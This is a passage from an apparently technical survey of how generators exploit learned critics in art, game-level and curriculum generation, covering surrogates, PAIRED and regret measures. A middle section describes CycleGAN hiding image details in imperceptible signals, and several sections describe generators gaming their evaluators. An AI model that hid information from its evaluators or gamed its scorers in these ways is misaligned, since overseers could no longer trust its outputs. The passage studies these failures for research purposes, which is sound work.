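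Blair, in *Adversarial evolution and deep learning*, ran the process for much longer, 600 to 1,000 rounds. He used between 8 and 45 photographs of a landmark as the reference set and kept every earlier generated image as a reject. The results remained abstract. One image from the Taj Mahal run reminded Blair of a bird, totem pole or kite, though he could still trace some of its shapes and colours to the photographs. He wanted abstract art, and the search favoured short programs, which may be unable to draw anything like a photograph. If so, the condition in the convergence argument fails, because a generator that can't reach the reference set can only search for new exploits.

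Even if co-adaptation converges, it may converge on the wrong result. Machado and colleagues acknowledged that the critic might become unable to distinguish generated images from paintings while people could still see a difference in style. This would happen if the generated images matched the paintings on every feature the critic measures.

The reference set may also change between training rounds. When a critic in *Breaking the Mould* misclassified a real painting as a generated image, the researchers removed that painting from the reference set and trained again. They reasoned that the program had already explored the painting's style, and that most such paintings were unusual. Over 13 rounds they removed about 650 paintings, roughly 2.5% of the collection. Many were black-and-white engravings and drawings, but those removed in the last round included four of Monet's paintings of Waterloo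 Bridge. The researchers could easily identify the evolved images that had caused the confusion.

This differs from the joint drift described above because the generated images kept their "reject" labels. But the generator's output now helped determine which human work counted as a good example. In a game, the equivalent would be deleting a designer's level because the generator had produced something like it, which over time would remove the designs the generator imitates best. That suited Correia and colleagues, whose aim was novelty, but a developer who wants reliable approval would be throwing away evidence of what good levels look like.

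### Forgetting, cycling and disengagement

Coevolution, in which two populations or models adapt to each other, can stop making progress in several ways. One is forgetting, in which a critic stops rejecting something it once rejected. A network fits the data it currently trains on, so if old rejects leave the training set, later updates can undo what it learned from them. If the generator then returns to its earlier designs, the two sides can repeat the same sequence indefinitely, which is called cycling. The two-variable model shows cycling in its simplest form. With $h = 0.1$, it completes a cycle about every 63 steps, returning to gap widths that the critic had already learned to mark down.

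In *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning*, Soderlund and Blair measured how much worse a critic performs when it trains only on recent images. A program evolved one new image per round for 500 rounds, with handwritten digits as the reference set. The critic trained either on all earlier generated images or only on those from the last ten rounds, and it either started each round with fresh random weights or kept its weights from the round before. They ran each combination ten times.

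The researchers then gave the final critics images from other runs. The table shows the average rejection score for late images from the runs with a full memory and fresh weights, where 100% would mean that the critic rejects every image with certainty:

| How the critic trained | Average rejection score |
|---|---|
| Last ten rounds, fresh weights | 2.0% |
| Last ten rounds, weights kept | 35.3% |
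| All rounds, weights kept | 60.0% |
| All rounds, fresh weights | 62.4% |

The critic with the shortest memory accepted almost everything. Forgetting may be the cause, but this critic also had only ten generated images to learn from instead of 500. The second row is better evidence about memory, because those critics trained on the same short window but their old weights retained some of what they had learned from earlier images. This kind of forgetting also occurs in critics of game levels, and one common countermeasure is to keep old samples and replay them during training.

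A full memory doesn't guarantee that the critic will reject every past exploit either. In *Breaking the Mould*, the critic for round 6 still classified 28 earlier generated images as paintings after training. The number of approved images then rose from 366 to 1,105, which Correia and colleagues attribute to the program returning to imagery that this critic had failed to rule out.

Co-adaptation can also settle into what Soderlund and Blair call a mediocre stable state, where neither side improves although the generated content is still poor. In disengagement, one side gets so far ahead that the other has nothing to learn from. If a critic scores every level in a batch 0.00, or every level 0.5, the search has no way to favor a nearly playable level over a hopeless one. A critic that rejects everything approves no bad levels, but it doesn't help the generator make good ones.

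Much of the practical work in these experiments went into avoiding this. Machado and colleagues ignored training errors smaller than 0.3 so that the network's outputs would spread out instead of gathering at 0 and 1. Soderlund and Blair adjusted how long they trained each critic, since too much or too little training could leave the generator unable to reach its target. On colour photographs, their method took about two minutes on average to produce a new image, but the search still sometimes ran for an hour because no candidate scored well enough. In some later runs they stopped the search after 200,000 evaluations and kept the best image so far, which was sometimes a pattern of diagonal stripes.

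### Networks that cooperate through hidden signals

When the generator and critic train against each other, any blind spot that the generator exploits raises the critic's loss, so training pushes the critic to correct it. That pressure disappears if both networks train to reduce the same loss, and training instead makes both better at using any shortcut that lowers it.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a clear example in image translation. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without needing matched pairs. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and a second network, $G$, turns a map $y$ back into a photograph. Two discriminators check that the results look like real maps and real photographs. $F$ and $G$ also share a loss for failing to recover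 the original after a round trip:

$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert$$

The designers hoped that $F$ would preserve the meaning of the photograph in the visible map, with roads and parks where they appear in the photograph. But the same map fits many photographs with different roof colours and trees, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information for $G$ to recover the original.

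The trained pair recovered the missing details anyway. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet $G$ restored the dots almost perfectly. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found faint variation across areas that had looked solid. $F$ had encoded the details in changes too small for people to notice, and $G$ had learned to decode them.

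They tested this by disturbing the map before $G$ received it. Random pixel noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied slowly across the image had little effect, which indicates that most of the information was in the fine detail and not in the visible map.

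Chu and colleagues could also take almost any map and find an invisible change that made $G$ produce a photograph of their choice. The change needed became smaller as CycleGAN trained. So $G$ was becoming more sensitive to the signal while $F$ learned to write it, and Chu and colleagues describe $G$ as cooperating in an attack on itself. This requires no intention from either network, because both sets of updates reduce the shared loss.

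$G$'s success at reconstruction works as a score for $F$, although $G$ is not a critic that approves content, and the same thing could happen with generated levels. Suppose a level generator receives a number for the requested difficulty, and a critic learns to estimate that number from the finished level. If both train to make the estimate match the request, and the data includes no playtests, the generator can encode the number in the arrangement of background tiles. The estimates would become perfect even if every level were equally hard to play. Retraining the critic on more of these levels would only make it better at decoding the tiles.

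Researchers can remove a hidden signal if they know where to look. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) used CycleGAN to make training images for a program that outlines cell nuclei in microscope pictures, and added a filter that strips fine detail from the generated images. On two public datasets, the program did better when it trained on the filtered images, so the hidden signal had made the generated data less useful. A filter like this would not remove a message in background tiles, because the tiles are part of the level's visible content. A better test would be to change the decorations but not the playable layout, since the estimated difficulty should then stay the same.

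## Game levels judged by discriminators, surrogates and playing agents

Most experiments on retraining a critic used pictures, and only a person could judge whether an approved picture looked like a painting. With a game level, a program can often check the critic by playing the level or searching for a path through it. Researchers have done this for GAN discriminators, surrogates that predict the outcome of a playtest, and the value estimates of agents that are learning the game. The most detailed studies are several years old and used small networks, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. Their failures are still instructive because many come from the critic's inputs and what its score rewards, which using a larger network doesn't change.

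### Mario levels from one example

In *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN on a single level of *Super Mario Bros.* They slid a window one screen (28 tiles) wide along the level, one tile at a time, which gave 173 training examples. Each example shared 27 of its 28 columns with the next, so the whole set covered only 200 columns of tiles. The discriminator received a grid showing which of ten tile types was in each position. It was given no information about how far Mario can jump, and it judged only one screen at a time.

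After training, Volz and colleagues discarded the discriminator and kept the generator, which turns 32 numbers into a screen of tiles. To find inputs that produced good levels, they used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples batches of candidates and gradually shifts its sampling towards the better ones. They scored the levels with a fitness function instead of the discriminator.

In the simplest tests, fitness measured how close a level's share of ground tiles was to a chosen target. The search reached the target in almost every run, except when the target was 20%. But a score based on tile counts has the same weakness as the discriminator. Volz and colleagues warned that a level with the best possible score might be unplayable, especially if the score favoured little ground and many enemies.

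They therefore also had an agent play the levels, using the program that won the 2009 Mario AI competition. If the agent got through a fraction $p$ of the level and jumped $j$ times, the score was

$$F = \begin{cases} -p & \text{if } p < 1 \\ -p - j & \text{if } p = 1 \end{cases}$$

where lower is better. A level that the agent couldn't finish always scored worse than one it could, and each extra jump improved the score of a finished level. Jumps served as a rough measure of difficulty.

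The search still tried some unplayable levels, but they scored poorly because the agent failed on them. The agent could not detect broken pipes, because the four tile types that make up a pipe all behave like solid ground and a missing piece makes no difference to how the level plays. Some of the best-scoring levels had incomplete pipes. The discriminator received the pipe tiles and could in principle have learned to reject incomplete pipes, but random samples from the GAN sometimes had them too. This looks like critic weakness rather than critic exploitation, since the results give no sign that pipes broke more often as scores improved.

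The jump count would be easier to exploit, since an agent stuck under an overhang can jump many times and a level may look difficult merely because it traps the agent. Volz and colleagues averaged ten playthroughs per level to reduce the effect of such outliers. They also described the agent as superhuman, so a level it finished could still be too hard for people.

In their 2025 benchmark, Khalifa and colleagues explicitly required Mario levels to have unbroken pipes, few floating enemies and some flat ground, and to be completed by a search agent. They ran random search and two evolutionary algorithms ten times each, for 200 generations of 100 candidates. The best starting scores were around 0.13 out of 1, and the more successful evolutionary algorithm raised them by 141%, to roughly 0.3. No level met all the requirements, so the search did not fail by exploiting the evaluator. They add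 that even a generator that passes the tests is only good for the hypothetical player built into them.

### Letting generated levels into the training set

In *Bootstrapping Conditional GANs for Video Game Level Generation*, Rodriguez Torrado, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) measured how often a GAN generates playable levels for a small dungeon game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding or killing monsters. As a baseline, the researchers adapted the Mario GAN and trained it on 45 human-designed levels. Only 19.4% of the levels it generated were playable, so training a generator against a discriminator to produce realistic levels can still leave most of them unplayable.

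The researchers then added self-attention to the network so that distant parts of a level could influence each other directly, and gave both the generator and the discriminator a count of each tile type. These changes address requirements involving distant tiles or tile counts, which GANs tend to miss.

They also introduced bootstrapping. After each training epoch, the generator produced new levels and a program checked whether they were playable. Playable levels that differed enough from the existing training set were added to it, and the discriminator learned to treat them as real examples. To pass, a level needed exactly one player, one key and one door, with paths from the player to both the key and the door. It also needed a wall around the edge, and enemies could fill no more than 60% of the empty space.

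| Network | Human-designed training levels | Playable | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline GAN | 45 | 19.4% | 39.4% |
| New network, no bootstrapping | 45 | 58% | 37.6% |
| Baseline GAN | 5 | 24.6% | 98% |
| New network with bootstrapping | 5 | 47% | 60.3% |

The results with five training levels are weaker evidence for bootstrapping than they appear, because the network changed as well. With 45 levels, the new network tripled the share of playable levels without any bootstrapping. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues did not report results for the new network on five levels without bootstrapping, so these figures don't show how much the extra training data contributed.

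Bootstrapping resembles the joint drift described earlier, in which a critic retrains on content it has approved. But in bootstrapping, fixed rules determine which generated levels are added to the training set as real, so a level that the discriminator wrongly rates as realistic is added only if it also passes the rules. A level with two keys, for example, is excluded whatever score the discriminator gives it.

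The rules still leave a lot of room for drift. They don't involve running the game, so a monster right next to the player's starting position doesn't count against a level. The generator could also have moved towards rooms crowded with enemies, up to the 60% limit. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues found that the playable levels they displayed had few enemies, like the human designs, which suggests that this drift didn't happen. But they displayed only four such levels, and the playability figures can't show whether it happened because they appear to come from the same rules that chose the training data.

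The high duplicate rates are a sign of partial mode collapse. Even with bootstrapping, about 60% of the output was duplicates, although the program had kept near-copies out of the training set. The playable generated levels were also more alike than human designs. Two human levels differed in 33.3 tiles on average, compared with 24.3 for the new network and 19.1 for the baseline.

The researchers suggested that a neural network could further reduce duplicates by choosing which levels to add. This would be fairly safe if the network only ranked levels that had already passed the rules. If it replaced the rules, a learned critic would determine what the discriminator learns to accept, and joint drift would become possible.

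More recent work still checks playability separately from the discriminator. *Expanding Horizons of Level Diversity via Multi-objective Evolutionary Learning* (2025) evolves a set of generators for Mario levels and estimates how likely each one is to produce a playable level. A set of generators can cover more designs than a single one, but these all train against the same discriminator, so they may well reproduce its errors.

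### Surrogates outside their training range

Training a surrogate requires the results of many playtests, whereas a discriminator can be trained from a handful of levels. In *Using a Surrogate Model of Gameplay for Automated Level Design*, Karavolos, Liapis and Yannakakis built a surrogate for a two-player shooter. They generated 100,000 combinations of a map and two character classes, and had simple agents play two matches on each. The surrogate learned to predict the match's length and the first player's share of the kills from a top-down view of the map and the properties of both characters, such as health, speed and weapon accuracy.

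In tests on held-out matches, the model explained 91% of the variation in kill share but only 57% of the variation in match length. Match length was harder to predict partly because most matches lasted around 300 seconds. Only 2% lasted less than 200 seconds, and 4% lasted more than 500. The researchers also excluded matches that reached the 600-second time limit.

They then used a genetic algorithm to adapt a hand-made map for 25 pairings of character classes, aiming for an even match that lasted 200, 300 or 600 seconds. The surrogate alone scored the candidates. The 600-second target was at the edge of what the surrogate could have learned, because every match in its training data had ended before then.

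Karavolos and colleagues simulated each final map ten times to measure the search's actual results. In the table, "improvement" means how much closer the simulated matches came to the target than matches on the original map did, and "discrepancy" is the gap between the predicted and simulated distances from the target.

| Target length | Improvement | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds | −10% ± 18% | 0.14 |
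| 300 seconds | 7% ± 7% | 0.13 |
| 600 seconds | 28% ± 4% | 0.23 |

The surrogate was least accurate for the longest matches, yet the maps for those matches improved the most. Matches on the original map averaged about 266 seconds, which left a lot of room to lengthen them. All 25 pairings moved closer to the 600-second target, but by less than the surrogate predicted. A search can therefore make progress outside the surrogate's training range if the surrogate predicts the right direction of change.

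For the 200-second target, the surrogate predicted shorter matches than the simulations produced. Maps were further from the target than the original map for 14 pairings and closer for 10. The average change could easily be zero given its margin of error.

Errors in both directions fit the earlier argument that selection favours overrated candidates. A surrogate trained mostly on 300-second matches would normally predict durations near 300 seconds. But a search for long matches keeps maps whose match duration the surrogate overestimates, and a search for short matches keeps maps whose match duration it underestimates. Karavolos and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the uneven training data. The two explanations are compatible, because sparse data leaves larger errors for the search to select.

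A second experiment started from ten other maps. The discrepancy averaged 0.13 for maps from the generator that had produced the training data and 0.17 for maps by a human designer, so the surrogate did somewhat worse on unfamiliar designs. Across both groups, the average improvement was 35% for the longest target, 19% for the shortest and −11% for the 300-second target. The 300-second average was negative even though 173 runs improved the map and only 74 made it worse, because some starting maps were already almost perfect and a small change for the worse counted as a very large relative loss.

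The surrogate's scoring must have contributed to these losses, which Karavolos and colleagues attribute to random mutations that moved the search away from a good starting point. The algorithm copied the best-scoring tenth of the maps unchanged into each new generation, so a near-perfect starting map could be dropped only if the surrogate scored other maps at least as highly. The predicted score in these runs therefore held steady or rose while the true result got worse, which is critic exploitation on a small scale.

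The researchers could not say how often the surrogate had led the search to a false optimum, because a search that used only simulations would have taken too long. A run took 3.5 minutes with the surrogate and would have taken about 12 days with ten simulated matches per map. Later systems deal with this by simulating a small selection of candidates and retraining the surrogate on the results.

Even perfect predictions would have described only matches between these agents. On the original map, the second player's agent rarely picked up the armour in a corner that the designer had meant as a safe hiding place. The surrogate's training data would therefore contain little evidence that human players might value that corner.

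### A generator that aims for a value of zero

In *Fully Differentiable Procedural Content Generation through Generative Playing Networks*, Bontrager and Togelius (2020) trained the critic and the generator together. Their critic is the part of a reinforcement-learning agent that estimates future reward. A new level is the position at the start of a game, so the critic can evaluate it before anyone has played it.

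The agent's reward depends only on the result and how long it takes. A quick win is worth almost 1 and a very slow win almost 0. A quick loss is worth almost −1 and a very slow loss almost 0. A level that fails to load counts as −1. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in position $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the critic expects to follow, then the estimated value of the position is

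$$U(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

The agent learns to make this value as high as possible. The generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into a level, learns to reduce the average of

$$U(G(z))^2$$

The generator's loss is smallest when the estimated value is zero. Impossible levels have a value near −1, so at first the generator has to make them easier, which also helps the agent. Once the agent wins easily and the value becomes positive, the generator has to make levels harder. Bontrager and Togelius hoped that this would produce a steady supply of challenges matched to the agent's skill.

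Most reinforcement-learning agents discount future rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Bontrager and Togelius used no discount, because with one, the result of a long game would barely affect the value of its first frame, the only frame the generator controls. To compensate, they changed how the critic learns.

A value of zero is an imperfect definition of a good challenge. The critic's output doesn't distinguish an agent that quickly wins half its games and quickly loses the other half from one that always wins at the last moment, because both average zero.

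Bontrager and Togelius tested the system on the same Zelda-style game that the bootstrapping study used. One experiment started with no example levels, and the other started with five human-made levels, which the agent practised on and the generator also learned to reproduce. Every level in the random samples they displayed from each experiment was winnable, but most were open rooms with hardly any obstacles, only three had enemies, and all would be very simple for a person.

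During training, the generator went from complicated, unsolvable levels to simple ones and then to very easy ones, the opposite of the order a curriculum should follow. The critic's estimates closely followed the agent's actual average rewards, which converged on the target of zero, so inaccurate estimates do not explain the problem. Bontrager and Togelius concluded that the agent had never learned to play well in general. If it had, it would have beaten the simple levels quickly, and the generator would have had to make harder ones. The levels were a fair challenge for a poor player, so the problem was the agent's lack of skill rather than exploitation.

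They think the agent probably also had trouble telling solvable mazes from unsolvable ones, so open rooms would be safer for the generator to produce. A critic that can't judge mazes reliably doesn't reliably reward the generator for making good ones.

A separate problem was that the output tended to collapse into a single design after about 50 million frames of training. The basic objective does not reward variety, so the generator can fully satisfy it by repeatedly producing one level with a value of zero. In the experiment with example levels, Bontrager and Togelius added separate updates that pushed pairs of levels apart. They measured the distance between levels using the agent's internal representation, so the measure of variety also came from a learned model. They also found that updating the generator too many times in a row reduced variety.

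### Forgetting what a broken level is worth

Bontrager and Togelius also found that the critic became less accurate on broken levels during training. A level without a player, key or door doesn't load, so its true value is always −1. Early in training the generator made many such levels, and the critic correctly valued them at about −1. As these levels became rarer, the critic's estimates of them rose.

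The researchers suggest that the later broken levels may have been more unusual and therefore harder to recognise, but they think it more likely that the agent had forgotten about such levels after millions of updates. Saving some of the early broken levels and scoring them again with the later critic would show which explanation is right. If their estimates had risen, forgetting would be the cause.

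Forgetting weakens the generator's penalty for producing broken levels. If the critic's estimate for such a level rises from −1 to −0.5, the generator's loss on it falls from 1 to 0.25, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the estimate halves. At an estimate of zero, a level that doesn't load would count as an ideal challenge.

There is no sign that the generator exploited the critic's worsening estimates of broken levels, since those levels stayed rare. If the generator started making them again, the agent would receive −1 each time it tried to play one, and the critic could relearn their value. This could lead to cycling, but not to joint drift in which both models come to accept broken levels for good, because the game engine supplies the −1 and neither model can change it.

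Bontrager and Togelius also considered another way the generator could exploit the critic. Because it learns by following gradients through the critic, it could have found noise-like patterns similar to those that fool image classifiers. They expected training the generator to reproduce human-made levels to steer it towards structures like those in the levels instead.

They report no measurement of such patterns, but there are reasons to expect fewer than with an image classifier. The generator here aims for zero, so it gains nothing by overshooting, whereas one that maximises a score benefits from ever larger errors. The agent also keeps playing the generated levels, so the critic learns their true rewards. Samples were winnable even in the experiment that gave the generator no human-designed levels to imitate. But a small sample from the end of training can't show how often such patterns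 appeared earlier. The rising estimates for broken levels also show that the critic made errors a generator could have used, even if this one didn't.

### Impossible tracks and unsolved levels

The clearest case of exploitation in level generation comes from a system whose evaluator stopped learning. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation*, Gisslén, Eakins and colleagues (2021) trained one agent to build tracks for a platform game and a racing game, and another to complete them. The builder received a reward for the solver's progress, and a control setting determined whether it should also help the solver or make it fail. They wanted the tracks to be hard but possible.

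To test whether the solver needed to keep learning, Gisslén and colleagues froze a trained solver and continued training the builder at the maximum difficulty setting. The builder converged on impossible tracks, with gaps that the solver repeatedly tried to jump but could never cross. The mistake was to treat a fall as evidence of a fair challenge, since the falls were real and no prediction was wrong. They give no numbers for this result, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

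Once the solver could learn again, it stopped attempting impossible jumps. The builder then caused more falls with jumps the solver would try, and switched to long but possible jumps between small platforms. Between the easiest and hardest settings, the average distance between platforms rose from 6.73 to 7.46 metres and the average platform size fell from 5.95 to 4.01 metres.

These tracks could still have exploited some peculiarity of that one solver. Tests with solvers trained on other tracks help to check this. On the platform game, the solver trained with the builder completed 82.4% of the builder's easiest tracks and 18.3% of its hardest. A solver trained on tracks from a rule-based generator completed 77.6% and 5.3%. The hard tracks were therefore also hard for a solver that the builder had never trained against. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) uses the same basic arrangement, rewarding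 its generator according to the performance of a team of learning agents instead of a fixed formula.

An agent can also fail a level because of its own limits rather than the level's design. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, evolved levels for two games and used two other players to approve them. They rejected a level as too easy if an agent making random moves could win it, and as too hard if a tree-search program, which plans by simulating possible moves, could not. Every approved level therefore had at least one known solution.

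The neural networks often failed to solve the levels they trained on, even though the tree search had approved them as solvable. They solved only 173 of 1,353 approved levels in a Zelda-style game with several doors, and 380 of 448 in the space game *Solar Fox*. Dharna and colleagues found that the Zelda score was part of the problem, because an agent could earn more by killing monsters than by winning. When the reward was based on reaching the goal, the share of these multi-door levels solved rose to 29%. If the networks had decided which levels were possible, they would have rejected most of the solvable multi-door levels. The tree search avoids this, but it needs a fast simulator that can try out moves in advance.

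### Scores in recent level generators

Researchers who train level generators by reinforcement learning still often use computed scores instead of a learned critic. Earle, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem*, describe these scores as proxies for level quality and note that constantly recalculating them slows training. They have several agents edit a level at once, so the program calculates the score fewer times per edit. This saves time without adding a surrogate's prediction errors, but the generator still optimises a proxy.

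*Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) shows how narrow a proxy for playability can be. It trains a level generator for *Lode Runner*, a platform game in which the player collects gold, and rewards the generator for placing gold that the player can reach. A search program checks which pieces are reachable under simplified game rules. By this measure, only 22.67% of the original *Lode Runner* levels are playable.

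People designed the original levels to be completed, so the measure evidently rejects many good designs. These rejections won't lead the generator to produce broken levels, but it has no incentive to make levels that depend on moves the simplified rules leave out. A surrogate trained on the program's verdicts would learn the same restriction, and would look accurate in any test that treated those verdicts as correct.

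Language models have also started to write the scoring functions. In *PCGRLLM* (2025), a language model turns a short story into a reward function, a generator trains on it, and the model uses feedback on the result to revise the function, aiming to match the generated levels more closely to the instructions. Because the evaluator changes in response to the generator's output, the two can in principle co-adapt, and anything the language model misses in one batch of levels can carry over into the next reward function. Unlike a discriminator's weights, though, a reward function is code that developers can read. They can also run it on a game's original levels before training starts, and this kind of check shows how narrow the *Lode Runner* measure is.

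## Automated curricula judged by predictions of difficulty and regret

A level can be playable and original but still useless for training an agent. The agent learns almost nothing from another win if it already wins every time, and it gets no reward to learn from if the level is impossible or so hard that it never wins. A task can also be suitably difficult but irrelevant to the designers' goals. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions*, give the example of training a self-driving car to do flips.

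Random generation mostly produces levels that are too easy or too hard. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trained agents to steer a simulated robot through random obstacle courses. Averaged over training, the agents succeeded on 69% of attempts but solved the median level 99% of the time. Nearly all their failures were on levels they hardly ever solved, and very few levels were of intermediate difficulty. An automated curriculum needs an approver that can find those few. Playing every candidate many times would identify them but takes a lot of computation, so many systems use a prediction instead.

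The agent changes over time, as do the generator and the critic. Suppose a critic correctly predicts that an agent has a 50% chance of solving a level. If the agent solves it 95% of the time a week later, the prediction is now wrong, even though neither the critic nor the level has changed. Developers therefore need saved copies of all three models to find out why a critic's predictions no longer match playtests.

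### A judge trained on real attempts

Racanière and colleagues call their generator the setter, their critic the judge and their agent the solver. In one task, the solver must find a given colour, or two colours side by side, in a furnished 3D room. This can be hard. If nothing in the room is green, for example, the solver may have to carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the boundary between them to see green. In a second task, "alchemy", the solver combines coloured objects in a small grid world.

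The solver gets a reward $R_g$ of 1 if it achieves the goal $g$ and 0 if it runs out of time. The judge outputs a number $J(g)$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a predicted probability of success. It learns by minimising the average cross-entropy loss, which for a single attempt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(J(g)) & \text{if } R_g = 1 \\ -\log\left(1-\sigma(J(g))\right) & \text{if } R_g = 0 \end{cases}$$

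If the judge predicts a 90% chance of success, its loss is about 0.11 when the attempt succeeds and about 2.30 when it fails. Every label comes from a real attempt, so the judge's predictions are continually checked against actual results on the goals the setter currently proposes.

The setter $S$ takes random noise $z$ and a requested success probability $f$, and outputs a goal $S(z,f)$. The network is invertible, so the researchers can also calculate how likely it is to propose any particular goal. It trains on the sum of three losses:

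$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{validity}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\left(S^{-1}(g+\xi, f)\right)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feasibility}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(J(S(z,f)) - \sigma^{-1}(f)\right)^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{coverage}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(S(z,f))\right]$$

The validity loss makes the setter more likely to propose goals that the solver has already achieved, even if it was attempting something else at the time. This keeps the setter away from goals that no agent could achieve. (The term $\xi$ is a little noise to prevent overfitting.) The feasibility loss matches the judge's prediction to the requested probability, which keeps difficulty suited to the solver's current ability. The coverage loss is lowest when the setter spreads its proposals widely, which counteracts mode collapse.

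Only the feasibility loss involves the judge. Suppose the setter receives a request for a 50% goal and the judge rates its proposal at 90%. In log-odds, the scale on which $J$ works, the target is 0 and the prediction is about 2.2, so the loss is about 4.8. The gradient, passed back through the judge, indicates which changes to the goal would lower the prediction, and the setter's weights are updated accordingly. The judge's weights stay fixed during this step. If they also changed to reduce the feasibility loss, the two networks would share a loss, as in the CycleGAN example, and the judge could reduce it by predicting 50% for the same easy goal.

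### What the setter's losses prevent

Racanière and colleagues removed the validity, feasibility and coverage losses in different combinations and ran each version three times. For pairs of colours, the hardest version of the 3D task, removing any one of the three made the solver substantially worse. For single colours, several subsets of the losses were enough. The judge contributed least in alchemy, where the validity and coverage losses were necessary and were enough to produce a usable curriculum, while the judge's feasibility loss only made results more consistent.

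The goals changed as expected. Without the coverage loss, the setter proposed less varied colour pairs early on, and their variety fell further later. With only the coverage loss, the proposals quickly became almost as varied as possible, but most were impossible, either for any agent or for the current solver.

As with Bontrager and Togelius's generator, the setter aims for a target value and the judge is trained on real attempts, which limits how much the setter can gain from the judge's errors. For single-colour goals, the solver's average success rates were close to the requested 25%, 50% and 75%, but slightly higher, presumably because the judge lagged behind the improving solver.

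A judge's predictions can be accurate on average even when the curriculum is useless. If half the goals are trivial and half are impossible, and the judge cannot tell them apart, its best prediction is a 50% success rate for all of them. That average is correct, but none of the goals has intermediate difficulty. This could easily happen when the possible goals change from room to room and the judge cannot see the room. If a colour is easy to find in half the rooms and absent from the rest, the judge would rate it 50% in every room.

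Racanière and colleagues tested versions in which the setter and judge did or did not have this view. Solvers did better with it, but even without it they did better than with random goals. In alchemy, the solver's performance without the view tended to rise and then decline. This may be because the judge couldn't tell rooms apart, but the researchers left the cause open.

Correct labels also don't help when the definition of success is wrong. In alchemy, Racanière and colleagues had to withhold the reward when the solver hadn't picked anything up, because the setter could otherwise find trivial solutions. Even a judge that predicted those successes perfectly would not have stopped the setter from exploiting the reward rule.

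None of the three losses rewards the setter for proposing goals relevant to what a designer wants. For designers who know which goals they want, Racanière and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the setter's proposals with examples of those goals, and a fourth loss that rewards the setter when its proposals resemble the examples. They used a Wasserstein discriminator because it can still guide the setter when the proposals and examples don't overlap, which is likely early in training, when the setter's goals are easy.

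The discriminator helped a lot when the desired goals were pairs of 12 bright colours. A solver trained only on those pairs learned nothing. A solver with the ordinary setter eventually learned them, but one with the targeted setter learned them much sooner. In alchemy, training directly on the desired goals worked better at first, but the targeted setter later produced better results.

Racanière and colleagues also compared their system with Goal GAN, an earlier method whose discriminator learns to recognise goals of intermediate difficulty. The two performed about equally well when the agent only had to reach a location. On the colour tasks, Goal GAN tended to propose goals that were too easy. The researchers suggest that its discriminator used most of its capacity to separate possible goals from impossible ones, which their own system does mainly through the validity loss.

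### Regret and its substitutes

A success probability doesn't show how much better an agent could do. Regret does, because it compares the agent's return with the best achievable return:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level and $U$ is the expected return. Regret is zero both on mastered levels, where the agent already matches the best policy, and on impossible levels, where even the best policy fails. Unsupervised environment design methods generate or select training levels, often by maximising regret while the agent learns to reduce it. If the two sides reach an equilibrium, and every solved level gives a higher return than any failed one, the agent can solve every solvable level.

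Calculating regret requires the best policy for each level, which nobody has for a complex task. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, substitutes a second agent, the antagonist. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, describe how it trains a generator to maximise the difference between the two agents' returns:

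$$U(\pi_{\text{antagonist}},\theta) - U(\pi_{\text{student}},\theta)$$

Impossible levels score zero because both agents fail, and very easy ones score zero because both succeed. But solvable levels also score zero if they require a skill that neither agent has. Mead and colleagues found this in mazes where a locked door can block the way until the agent fetches a key. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the student, so nothing ensures that it learns to use the key either. The generator is therefore unlikely to make levels that require the key, and students trained with PAIRED performed extremely poorly on test levels that required it.

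Other methods use the agent's own critic, as Bontrager and Togelius did to judge game levels. Positive value loss, or PVL, measures how much better an episode went than this critic expected:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t, 0), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

$V(o_t)$ is the future reward the critic predicts from observation $o_t$, and $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at one step, which is the reward received plus the change in predicted future reward. $A_t$ adds up these errors from step $t$ to the end of the episode, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight on later errors shrinks. PVL is the average of $A_t$ over the episode, with negative values counted as zero.

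Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, replaces the unknown best return with the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the agent has obtained on the level:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\right)$$

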